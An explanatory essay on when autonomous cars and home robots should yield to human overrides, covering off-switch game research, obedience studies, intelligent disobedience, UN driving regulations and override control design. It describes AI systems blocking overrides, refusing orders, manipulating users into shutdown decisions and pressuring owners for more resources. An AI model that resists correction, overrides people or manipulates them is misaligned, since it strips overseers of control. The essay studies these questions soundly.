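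That limit depends on how often the AI errs and how much harm its errors do. If 1 action in 100 is bad and each bad action does 20 units of harm, deferring to the supervisor is worthwhile only if she stops fewer than about 1.8 per cent of good actions. If each bad action does 1,000 units of harm, the limit rises to about 91 per cent, so deferring can be worthwhile even if she stops most good actions.

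Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model an erring person much as Duroselle did, as someone who usually chooses well but sometimes slips:

probability that she allows the action = 1 / (1 + e^(−U/β))

Here a high β means an erratic person, the reverse of its meaning in Duroselle's formula. At β = 10, she stops about 27 per cent of the good actions in this example and misses about 12 per cent of the bad ones, much like the erring judge. At β = 5, those figures fall to 12 and 2 per cent, and deferring to her is worth about 7.9, so deferring is again the better choice.

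A false belief can make someone get the same important decision wrong every time. The driver in the lane example rejects the fast lane on every trip, even though it is clearly the best by the true numbers. The formula assumes that people rarely get important decisions wrong, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) makes a similar assumption. An AI that treats the driver's errors as random slips will trust her too much about crash risks and too little about everything she understands.

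Benavoli and colleagues also have the robot learn what the person wants from her past choices, and find that it leaves the switch alone only if it is still unsure. So the reason to defer may weaken as a robot learns what its owner wants. Making the robot permanently less sure than its evidence warrants is a poor remedy, because Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that such a robot defers more but does less good, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

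They accept that some people should not have access to an off switch. For example, they think it would be irresponsible for a car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool to show her a big red off switch, because the goal is clear and she is a very poor judge of driving.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even a perfectly rational person may not know everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an assistant that has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is old or modern. All four combinations are equally likely.

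| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 2.0, for an average of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user makes no mistakes here, but under the best plan the assistant still acts without asking her half the time.

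Garber and colleagues prove that one side can make all the decisions without any loss if it knows everything the other side knows, or if the other side can share everything it has observed. An assistant that could tell the human "this is old code" would not need to bypass anyone. However, they also show that adding a limited communication channel can make the assistant defer less under the best plan.

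A car can't describe everything it has detected in the half-second before a driver swerves. A household robot usually has more time, so it can say "I've seen the dog" before its owner presses the stop button.

### When the AI's own model is wrong

All these calculations use the AI's own estimates. The main objection to limiting overrides is that doing so assumes the AI knows better than the person, which is the point in dispute.

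Suppose the AI in the example thinks that 10 per cent of its actions are bad, but the true figure is 30 per cent. It calculates a value of 7 for acting and 6.1 for deferring to the erring judge, so it bypasses her. The true values are 1 and 4.3. Bypassing her gains 0.9 if the AI's estimate is right but loses 3.3 if the true figure is 30 per cent. It is worth doing only if the chance of this error is below about 21 per cent, and an overconfident AI is unlikely to judge that chance well.

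In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulate a person giving orders to a robot. She knows what she wants but sometimes gives a poor order, and the robot can either follow each order or do what it thinks she wants. They measure the robot's *obedience*, the probability that it follows an order, and its *autonomy advantage*, the average reward it gains over a robot that always obeys. They prove that the best possible robot always obeys only if the person never errs.

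In each round of the simulations, the robot chose among ten actions, whose value depended on ten features. A robot that inferred the person's preferences from her orders achieved more value than an obedient one. It obeyed less as it learned, until it followed only her best orders. When the person was more erratic, its advantage took longer to appear but was eventually larger.

When the robot's model left out some of the features that the person cared about, however, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Adding irrelevant features was much safer, because the robot then obeyed more than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

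For example, suppose a household robot scores only cleanliness and speed, and its owner tells it to leave the dishes because the baby is asleep. The robot's model is too simple to represent her reason. No weighting of cleanliness and speed makes the order sensible, so the robot treats it as a mistake and starts noisily washing the dishes.

Milli and colleagues suggest a way for a robot to check whether its model of what a person wants is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders without exception. For each one, it works out what it would have done if that order were its only evidence of what the person wants. With the method of inference they recommend, a robot whose model includes all the right features should nearly always choose the action it was ordered to take. If its choices often differ from the orders, its model is probably missing something, and it should go on obeying.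 In the simulations, this check improved the results when features were missing and did no lasting harm otherwise.

"Should Robots Be Obedient?" concludes that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are reliable. The person in the paper's simulations understands how the world works, so the results don't show how a robot should treat someone with a false belief. The warning about unreliable models still applies to a car that hasn't detected a cyclist.

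### What a working override guarantees

Guiding a person is safer than blocking her because it limits the damage when the AI is the one that is wrong. Suppose the person is right about the world, sees the AI's real policy and has an override that works. One of her options is to take over throughout. She picks whichever response is best by her own beliefs, which are correct, so she does at least as well as she would by taking over. That gives

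result with the AI ≥ result of taking the best actions herself − total intervention costs

She therefore loses at most the total intervention cost because of the AI's error. With a cost of 0.1 per override and a discount factor of 0.95, that total is at most 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2, even if she has to override at every step.

The lane example shows how guiding differs from blocking. The table gives the expected results if the AI is right about the crash risks and if the driver is right instead.

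| What the AI does | If the AI is right | If the driver is right |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the slow lane, as she would | 4.90 | 3.95 |
| Takes the fast lane and yields when she overrides | 3.90 | 2.95 |
| Takes the middle lane and would yield | 7.57 | 3.68 |
| Takes the fast lane and blocks her override | 8.90 | −1.00 |

As long as the override works, a driver who is right gets at least 2.95, her best result minus the penalty of 1 for overriding. If the car blocks her, she gets −1.00. The middle lane is better than the slow lane if the AI has more than about a 9 per cent chance of being right, but blocking is better than the middle lane only if that chance is above 78 per cent.

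Even 78 per cent makes blocking look better than it is, because the true risk may be higher than either the system or the driver believes. If the brakes are failing and the true chance of a crash in the fast lane is 50 per cent, that lane is worth −45. A driver who notices the problem can still leave the lane if the override works.

The guarantee fails if the person is deceived about what the machine is doing. A driver can't object to the fast lane if the display shows a lower speed and a wider gap than the real ones. It also fails if she is too slow. If the car brakes late for a pedestrian, she may have only half a second to take over, so the option is of little use. It also fails for people who can't act at all, such as a sleeping passenger or a disabled owner whose robot has put the stop button out of reach.

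The override must also be good for something. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out three conditions under which an off switch guarantees that an AI does no net harm on average:

- *Obedience*: the AI shuts down whenever the person asks.
- *Vigilance*: the person asks whenever letting the AI continue would be worse, on average, than shutting it down.
- *Caution*: shutting down does no net harm in itself.

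The proof is that whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop, and an obedient AI stops. The overall result is therefore at least as good as always stopping, and caution means that always stopping has a value of at least zero.

The two-legged robot with the soup fails the third condition, because cutting its power makes it fall. Even a perfectly vigilant owner would have no safe way to use the switch. A maker who wants to rely on the owner's judgement has to give her a safe way to stop the robot first.

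Vigilance allows needless stops, which lose some of the benefit of having the robot but don't break the guarantee. Pressing the button too rarely does break it. So if stopping is harmless, tolerating mistaken stops is safer than discouraging them. That reasoning doesn't extend to a driver's override, because steering into the next lane can be far more dangerous than doing nothing.

### When guiding becomes manipulation

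Saarland Informatics Campus describes guiding policies as a way to "nudge" a person towards better decisions, which raises the question of when a nudge becomes manipulation. One useful test is whether the guidance would still work if the person knew about it. Choosing the middle lane passes this test. Suppose the car tells the driver, "I would prefer the fast lane, but I expect you to override it, so I'm taking the middle one." Knowing this changes neither her view of the lanes nor the penalty for overriding, so she still doesn't override the car. A false speed display fails the test because it stops working once she learns that it is false.

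Making an override harder to use, without blocking it, is more difficult to classify. Suppose a manufacturer openly made the wheel so stiff that the driver put up with the fast lane instead of overriding the car. If she was right about the risks, she would get −1.00, the same as if the car had blocked her. The harder an override is to use, the larger the errors a driver will tolerate from the AI, so a company that profits from fewer overrides should not be free to decide how hard they are.

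True information can also mislead people. The robot that cleared the bottles before the wine glass showed people nothing false, but it chose that order so that they would trust it by the time it reached for the glass. That was reasonable for a robot that never dropped anything. If it handled bottles well but glasses badly, the same order would lead its owner to trust it with glasses when she shouldn't.

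A good outcome doesn't rule out manipulation either. Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that can influence whether its user asks it to shut down. One version manipulates the user into giving the wrong instruction and then does the opposite, so it shuts down at the right times. The user gets what she wanted but has no control over the chatbot. In a log of outcomes, this chatbot would look as good as an honest one.

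Their three conditions also leave room for some manipulation, as they acknowledge. A vigilant person lets an AI continue as long as it does more good than harm, so a very useful AI can do a lot of harm without being stopped. It might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A household robot that saves its owner two hours a day could similarly pressure her into buying upgrades without giving her enough reason to switch it off.

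The owner's consent resolves much of the difficulty for a car or a home robot. The manufacturer can explain at the start that the machine sometimes chooses a compromise because it predicts an override, have the machine indicate when it is doing so, and let the owner turn the feature off. Consent is weaker in a shared home, where a visitor or a carer may never have seen the explanation.

### What the rules allow

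The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers cars that drive themselves in lane on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists, at up to 130 km/h, with a driver ready to take over. It lets the driver override the system at any time by braking harder than the system or by steering with enough force to rule out an accidental touch. Manufacturers may also let the accelerator override the system's speed, but pressing it must not make the system break the regulation's other requirements.

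An exception lets the system reduce or suppress any driver input if it has detected "an imminent collision risk due to this driver input". The regulation defines an imminent risk as one that braking at less than 5 metres per second squared can't avoid. At 72 km/h, a car braking at 5 metres per second squared needs 40 metres to stop, so steering towards a stationary truck 30 metres ahead would create an imminent risk. During an emergency manoeuvre, the system may also delay switching off until the danger has passed.

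The misinformed driver who moves into an empty slow lane creates no such risk, so the car has to let her change lanes. The exception still relies on what the car detects, which can be wrong. But it limits the dispute to whether something is in the way and how fast it is moving. Sensors can determine both much more reliably than anyone can estimate the risk of spending a whole trip in the fast lane.

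The regulation also prevents the kind of partial override seen in the 111 Autopilot crashes. When the system switches off, it must not automatically hand over to another function that keeps steering or controlling the speed. Emergency braking must stay available.

These rules are still changing. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) lists a July 2026 amendment that the responsible UN working party approved with changes. The amendment mainly covers how manufacturers and national authorities share information about local traffic rules.

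Level 2 cars come under a separate regulation on driver assistance. According to the text on EUR-Lex, drivers "always remain responsible for vehicle control" and must constantly monitor the road and the system. That is a strong reason for a Level 2 car to yield to its driver, since it is unfair to hold her responsible for a car that does not respond to her inputs.

Pedal errors are the easiest case for blocking, because a driver who presses the accelerator while meaning to brake has not decided to accelerate. UN Regulation No. 175 sets requirements for systems that control acceleration after a pedal error. It entered into force on June 23, 2025, and has 59 parties, according to the United Nations treaty record. According to UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for ‘pedal error’*, the technology detects objects in front of and behind the car and prevents sudden unwanted acceleration,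 and older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal. Such a system suits a driver facing a shop window in a car park, but on an open street like the one in Katy, there may be nothing close enough to detect when the driver first presses the pedal.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. The people overseeing a system must be able to disregard or override its output, and to halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. A stop that makes a robot collapse while carrying hot soup would not leave it in a safe state. The article also warns against relying too much on a machine, but not against wrongly overruling one. The Act leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle law, so Article 14 matters more for robots, and only for those that count as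 high-risk.

### Intelligent disobedience

A guide dog refuses to lead its handler into the road if a car is coming. Trainers call this *intelligent disobedience*. *See Spot Guide* (2024), which compares guide dogs with a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot, describes it as acting on something the dog understands about the surroundings and the handler doesn't, such as a speeding car or a sudden drop. The paper lists this behavior only as "possible" for the robot.

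Guide dogs are a good model for a system that refuses a command to go, but a poor one for a system that refuses a command to stop. A dog that won't move forward leaves its handler standing safely on the pavement, while a robot that ignores the stop button keeps doing something its owner wants it to stop.

Mirsky (2025), in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience*, describes five steps for a machine that may refuse an order:

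1. Keep a standing goal, such as the person's safety.
2. Work out what she wants now.
3. Work out how she plans to get it.
4. Check whether her plan conflicts with either goal.
5. If it does, suggest another plan, ask what she means or, if necessary, refuse.

The third step lets the machine raise problems early. A guide robot may detect that the next turn is safe but leads to a crossing its handler can't manage. It can propose another route at once instead of refusing at the kerb. Mirsky also gives the example of a robot vacuum that won't continue cleaning when it detects a small animal in its path. This refusal is easy to justify because it delays cleaning by only a few minutes and the owner probably hasn't seen the animal.

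Some machines give the person's command only partial weight. The guide robot in *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot* (2022) compares 40 possible paths, and a command to turn makes it more likely to choose a path in that direction but doesn't force it to. A command that comes a little early or late therefore won't send anyone into a wall. Other machines refuse some commands outright. *Rebellion and Disobedience as Useful Tools in Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2022) describes a handheld robot that helps a person lay red and black tiles in a pattern. It tracks progress, so it can detect when the pattern needs no more black tiles.

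*The Intelligent Disobedience Game* (Hornig and Mirsky, 2026) models the guide-dog situation mathematically. The person proposes an action, and the machine either carries it out or refuses, in which case nothing changes. The person can recognise an action that reaches her goal, but only the machine can tell which actions are harmful. It gains a point for refusing a harmful action and loses one for refusing a harmless action or carrying out a harmful one.

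If a safe path to the goal exists, they argue, the person and the machine will reach the goal when both play their best strategies. If no safe path exists, the pair can end up in a *safety trap*, where the machine keeps the person from harm indefinitely but she never gets what she wanted. For example, a robot that refuses to carry soup whenever the dog is in the room might never serve dinner.

Hornig and Mirsky's machine earns a point for each harmful order it refuses and needs no reward for reaching the goal, which they consider convenient. As a result, it scores higher by staying in a trap than by getting out. A home robot would be safer if it were also scored on serving dinner. Hornig and Mirsky also warn that a faulty machine could obey a harmful order. Their model assumes that the surroundings don't change, which is rarely true of a street or a kitchen.

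### Which refusals the person may overrule

Refusing is harder to justify when the person knows the risk and accepts it. In *ICRA Roboethics Challenge 2023* (2023), a care-home resident called Mohammed asks a robot to fetch his bag, which may contain cigarettes. The proposed robot follows the same five steps, infers that he wants to smoke and decides not to fetch the bag. Mohammed may understand the risks of smoking. If so, he and the robot disagree about what matters, and his order is not a mistaken intervention.

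*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that a machine should always give reasons for refusing, and that the person should be able to overrule some refusals.

| Reason for refusing | May the person overrule it? |
|---|---|
| The task is impossible | No |
| It endangers the person giving the order | Yes |
| It endangers others or the surroundings | No |
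| It would damage the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

When the machine refuses a command on legal or ethical grounds, a person can overrule it only if they understand which rule it would break and accept liability. In one example, a passenger who needs to get to hospital forces a robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn.

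Under this table, Mohammed could insist on his bag if smoking endangered only him. The staff might still allow the robot to refuse if he wanted to smoke in bed, because a fire would endanger the other residents.

The table conflicts with another part of the same paper. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that a blind person should not be able to force a robot guide dog to cross while a driver is running a red light. Yet the danger is to her, and the table lets her overrule a refusal meant to protect only herself. The conflict mostly disappears if the robot has to tell her what it has detected before she can insist. She has not accepted the risk if she doesn't know about the car, and she will almost certainly wait once she does.

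They also suggest that a car could refuse to hand over control at night if too many accidents have followed takeovers in the dark. This rule would block an override because of past accidents, even with no sign of an imminent collision. The accident record could easily be misleading, because drivers may take over at night mainly when the car is already in trouble. A manufacturer would first have to replay the takeovers to find out how many of the accidents would have happened even if the car had kept control.

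## Designing the controls through which people intervene

A manufacturer can change how often people intervene by changing how much effort an override takes, without making the machine refuse any command. A stiffer steering wheel, a cover over a button or an extra tap on a screen all increase that effort.

### How hard an override should be

In the lane example, the driver lets the car stay in the middle lane once the penalty for overriding exceeds 0.27, and in the fast lane once it exceeds 4.95. She overrides only when she expects to gain more than the penalty, so raising it deters the overrides she expects to gain least from, whether or not they are mistaken. A steering wheel stiff enough to keep her in the fast lane would also keep her there if she were right about the risks.

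A designer therefore has to find out which overrides each setting deters. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a manufacturer tests three steering forces over 10,000 trips each. A mistaken override loses 1 unit on average, and failing to make a justified one loses 20.

| Force needed | Mistaken overrides | Justified overrides deterred | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Medium | 60 | 1 | 80 |
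| Heavy | 30 | 5 | 130 |

The medium force does best. But if each deterred override lost 50 units, the totals would be 100, 110 and 280, and the light force would do best. The right setting can depend on a few rare events that a short trial may miss.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues write the cost as c(s), so it can vary with the situation. A car could make its wheel easier to turn in fog, for example, when its cameras are less reliable. But the cost is the same for every action the person might take in that situation. To make dangerous requests harder, a designer has to let the cost depend on the requested action too. Steering into an empty lane might have a cost of 0.1, and steering into an occupied one a cost of 5. The resisting wheel that Marcano and colleagues tested works roughly this way.

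Extra resistance is only as reliable as the car's estimate of the danger, so it should depend on what sensors measure well, such as a vehicle alongside. Stopping should normally stay easy. If a robot may fall when it loses power, its maker can add a large, easy-to-reach pause button that keeps the power on. This is safer than making the emergency stop harder to press.

### What happens when the driver turns the wheel

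On a Tesla Model 3, even a slight turning force on the wheel cancels the automatic steering, according to Tesla's *Autosteer*, a page of the owner's manual. If the car is set to start Autosteer with a single click, turning the wheel also cancels cruise control. If it is set to start with a double click, cruise control stays on after the steering cancels, which is the combination behind the 111 Autopilot crashes. Few drivers are likely to remember in an emergency which setting they chose months earlier.

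Autosteer uses the same wheel to check whether the driver is paying attention. It periodically prompts her to turn the wheel slightly, but not hard enough to take over. If she turns it a little too hard, she accidentally switches Autosteer off. A separate way of checking attention, such as a camera, would remove this source of accidental input.

An earlier edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, written for the Cybertruck, states that cruise control stays on when a driver disengages FSD by steering. The later Model S edition states that cruise control is unavailable while FSD is enabled, which suggests that a driver who steers now takes over the speed as well. Tesla also recommends practising disengagement somewhere without other road users.

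Since September 2026, FSD has also been able to switch itself back on if it determines that the driver disengaged it by accident, according to Gear Live's *Tesla's FSD Can Now Take the Wheel While You're the One Driving* (2026). This could prevent crashes in which nobody is steering, but the car could also mistake a deliberate override for an accidental one and undo it.

Other manufacturers keep steering assistance available when the driver steers. *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024), from the US insurers' road-safety institute IIHS, compares four systems. Ford's and Nissan's keep assisting while the driver moves the car within its lane. General Motors' stops, but can resume by itself once the driver has centred the car and stopped steering. Tesla's turns off and stays off until the driver reactivates it.

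IIHS showed videos to 1,260 owners of these cars and asked what they would do. When a pickup with a trailer was weaving in the next lane, owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were 48 per cent less likely than other owners to say they would keep driving hands-free, and 29 per cent more likely to say they would steer to one side. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that the nuisance of repeatedly reactivating a system afterwards discourages people from intervening.

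Owners of the Ford and Nissan systems were also 36 per cent more likely to say they would steer to one side on a clear, empty road, where this was unnecessary. An easy override seems to encourage needless interventions as well as useful ones, but a small movement within the lane does little harm if the assistance stays on. The survey measured intentions rather than driving, and people who choose different brands may differ in other ways. Most owners in both groups believed that their system kept helping while they steered, which means that many Tesla and General Motors owners were wrong about their own controls.

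### Sharing the wheel

If the driver and the automation both turn the wheel, the designer has to decide how hard the automation pushes. *The Effects of Driver Coupling and Automation Impedance on Emergency Steering Interventions* (Bhardwaj, Lu and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of this choice on 48 people in a simulator. A pedestrian, deer or vehicle entered the lane about a second ahead of the car, and the car steered around it. The automation pushed the wheel weakly for one group and about three times as hard for another. For the third group, the car ignored the driver's steering during the manoeuvre.

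Each person met eight obstacles that the car handled correctly. In the last drive, the automation either failed to react to an obstacle or steered into oncoming traffic for no reason.

| Collisions when the automation | Weak push | Strong push | Driver's steering ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered correctly | 29 of 128 | 6 of 128 | 0 of 128 |
| Failed to react | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Steered into oncoming traffic | 3 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 8 of 8 |

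The differences in the middle row are not statistically significant. The 29 collisions in the top row show how often drivers can spoil a correct manoeuvre by resisting it with their hands, though some were probably startled and did not choose to resist.

The strong push prevented about 18 more collisions than the weak one per 100 correct manoeuvres, but caused 50 more per 100 false swerves into oncoming traffic. If every collision is equally harmful, the strong push is better as long as fewer than about 26 per cent of the car's emergency manoeuvres are false swerves. If hitting an oncoming car does ten times as much harm, the limit falls to about 3.5 per cent. These limits are rough because each group experienced only eight false swerves. The experimenters had told participants that the automation would always help them, so real drivers might react sooner to a fault.

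Blending can also keep a driver ready for a failure that comes without warning. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 24 people overtook slower traffic in a virtual-reality simulator. The car controlled the speed, and in every automated run it steered towards a motorcyclist it had failed to detect. In one mode, the driver and the automation steered together throughout. In the other, torque above 0.2 newton-metres on the wheel gave the driver full control, and the automation gradually resumed steering once the torque had stayed below that level for a second.

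With blending, drivers reacted 1.33 standard deviations sooner, and their minimum time-to-collision was 0.35 standard deviations longer. George and colleagues detected the driver's reaction differently in the two modes, so the time-to-collision result is better evidence than the reaction-time result. All the drivers needed to intervene when the car failed, so the experiment could not show whether blending also leads to more mistaken interventions.

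Drivers felt less understood by the car when they and the automation pushed the wheel in opposite directions. But the car was following a recorded path and could not adapt to anyone, so a wheel that turns smoothly may give a driver the false impression that the car has recognised what she wants.

The wheel can also guide a driver after the car has asked her to take over. In Morales-Alvarez, Certad and colleagues' *Automated Driving Systems* (2022), 23 people were travelling at 80 km/h in a simulator when boxes fell onto the road 100 metres ahead. Gently turning the wheel towards the clear lane reduced collisions from 20 to 6 when drivers had been doing a visual task on a phone, and from 15 to 4 when they had been typing. Drivers with no other task often started steering sooner and overrode the guidance. The guidance was always right, so these results don't show what distracted drivers would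 do if it turned the wheel the wrong way.

Giving the driver and the automation fixed shares of control is riskier. In *Developing and evaluating an human-automation shared control takeover strategy*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2021) gave 32 drivers half the control after a takeover request and left the other half to a model of an expert driver. The average minimum time-to-collision increased, but people generally braked later, and several crashed when the car ahead braked without warning. A fixed half share can weaken an emergency stop. If the driver's braking would normally slow the car at 8 metres per second squared and the automation doesn't brake, the car slows at only 4. From 50 km/h, it then needs 24 metres to stop instead of 12.

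An adjustable share of control could avoid this, but Shehmar and colleagues tested their adaptive handover only in computer simulations and leave tests with human drivers to future work. Until those tests are done, a sensible design would gently blend the driver's steering with the car's in normal driving and apply the driver's hard braking in full.

### Questions for remote staff

An ambiguous question can lead a remote assistant to make a mistake. In the school-bus incident, the car's system asked the assistant whether the vehicle was "a school bus with active signals". "No" could mean that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. Two questions would be clearer: "Is this a school bus?" and "Are its red lights flashing or its stop arms out?" Each should allow the answer "I can't tell".

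The screen should show several seconds of video, because a single image can capture a flashing light while it is off. It should also state what the car will do after each answer, so the assistant knows that "No" will send the car past the bus.

People need time to use this information. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) studied how drivers in a simulator responded to a car's suggestions, with 54 people in each of two experiments. When drivers had more than 3.5 seconds, they gave a suggestion roughly the weight that its stated accuracy and their own priorities justified. With less time, they tended to choose the cautious action whatever the car suggested. Remote assistants do a different job, but they usually have much longer than 3.5 seconds when the car is stationary.

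Whether the car should ask a second person depends on its own evidence and on the harm a wrong answer could do. Suppose its software puts the chance that the bus signals are active at 80 per cent, and that assistants answer correctly 98 per cent of the time. After one "No", the chance that the signals are active is

0.8 × 0.02 / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.98) ≈ 7.5%

Suppose passing an active bus does 500 units of harm on average and waiting does 1. Going ahead then has an expected harm of about 38, so the car should wait and ask again. A second, independent "No" reduces the chance that the bus is active to about 0.17 per cent and the expected harm of going ahead to 0.8, so the car can go.

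Two people who look at the same poor picture do not make independent errors. If the second assistant repeats the first one's error half the time, the chance that "No" is wrong after two "No" answers is still about 4 per cent, and the car should keep waiting. The second assistant should see a different camera view and not the first answer. For the same reason, it is better to hide the software's estimate until the assistant has replied.

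If the assistant reports a danger that the car hasn't detected, the car should stay where it is. If the assistant reports that the way is clear but the car still detects flashing lights, it should ask someone else. The car should also keep checking after it starts to move, and discard an answer if the scene has changed since it asked. A faulty sensor could keep the car waiting forever, so it needs a last resort, such as turning round or calling for someone to come in person.

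A home robot can often choose an action that it can undo. If its owner says "yes" to throwing out a carton but the robot isn't sure that the carton is rubbish, it can put the carton aside and throw it away later.

### Showing what the machine has detected

Some people intervene because they think the machine has missed something, as many drivers did in Muslim and colleagues' experiment when a single oncoming car was far away. Showing them what the machine has detected should prevent some of these interventions. But an explanation that makes people trust the machine more may also stop them from intervening when they should.

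There is little evidence on how these two effects compare. Atakishiyev, Salameh and Goebel (2024) write in *Safety Implications of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that researchers had studied explanations mainly as a way to increase trust and transparency, and had not thoroughly explored their effects on safety. In George and colleagues' study, some drivers said that a subtle push on the wheel helped them understand what the car was about to do, while a strong push felt intrusive. Zhang and colleagues also tried voice alerts that became more urgent as drivers' choices got worse. The alerts improved people's decisions, but only eight people took part, and the researchers judged decisions by what the drivers themselves valued. Neither study counted needless and missed interventions separately.

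An invented example shows why both counts matter. Out of 1,000 situations that look doubtful to a driver, the car has missed a hazard in 20 and is acting correctly in the other 980. Without a message, she overrides 200 of the correct actions and 18 of the errors. With the message "Road clear", she overrides 100 correct actions and 14 errors. The message therefore prevents 100 needless overrides and 4 necessary ones. It does more harm than good if an error left uncorrected is more than 25 times as harmful as a needless override.

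"Road clear" is a poor message because a car that has missed a cyclist would display it too. A picture of what the car has detected is more useful, since the driver can notice that the cyclist isn't in it. This works only if the picture is complete. Tesla warns that FSD's display may not show everything the system takes into account, so when a cyclist is missing from the display, the driver can't tell whether the car has failed to detect them.

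If people act cautiously whatever the car suggests when they have less than 3.5 seconds to respond, a last-moment explanation will probably change little. A robot carrying soup should therefore say that it has seen the dog while the dog is still across the room.

Too many messages are also a burden. The model in *More Than Irrational* reduces the AI's reward for each hint it gives. If the attention a message takes is worth 0.1 units to the owner and a mistaken stop loses 3 units, the message is worth giving when it has more than about a 3 per cent chance of preventing a mistaken stop.

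### A short test plan

Most of these experiments lasted two hours or less, but people's behaviour changes over weeks. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that after a month of using Volvo's Level 2 system, people were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as they were at the start. A control that works well on the first day may therefore fail later.

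1. Compare at least two controls with the same AI, such as one that cancels the steering and one that suspends it. Assign people to them at random.
2. In a simulator, stage sound actions that look risky as well as real failures. Keep the failures rare, so that people don't learn to expect one. In George and colleagues' study every automated run contained a failure, while Bhardwaj and colleagues saved theirs for the last drive.
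3. Record the share of sound actions that people override with a worse expected result, and the share of failures that they don't correct. Count accidental inputs and harmless, needless stops separately.
4. Replay each error many times with varied traffic, or with people and pets in different places for a home robot, to estimate the average harm. For each control, multiply the number of errors of each kind by their average harm, then add the effort of all the interventions.
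5. Let people use the product normally for at least a month, then repeat the simulator test. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study that followed 14 new Autopilot users for a month and recorded how often they set off attention warnings. A test of controls could log every override in the same way.

The number of staged failures has to be large. If people correct all 8 staged failures, the true rate of missed failures could still be as high as 31 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 failures with no misses, spread over enough people that each person faces only a few.
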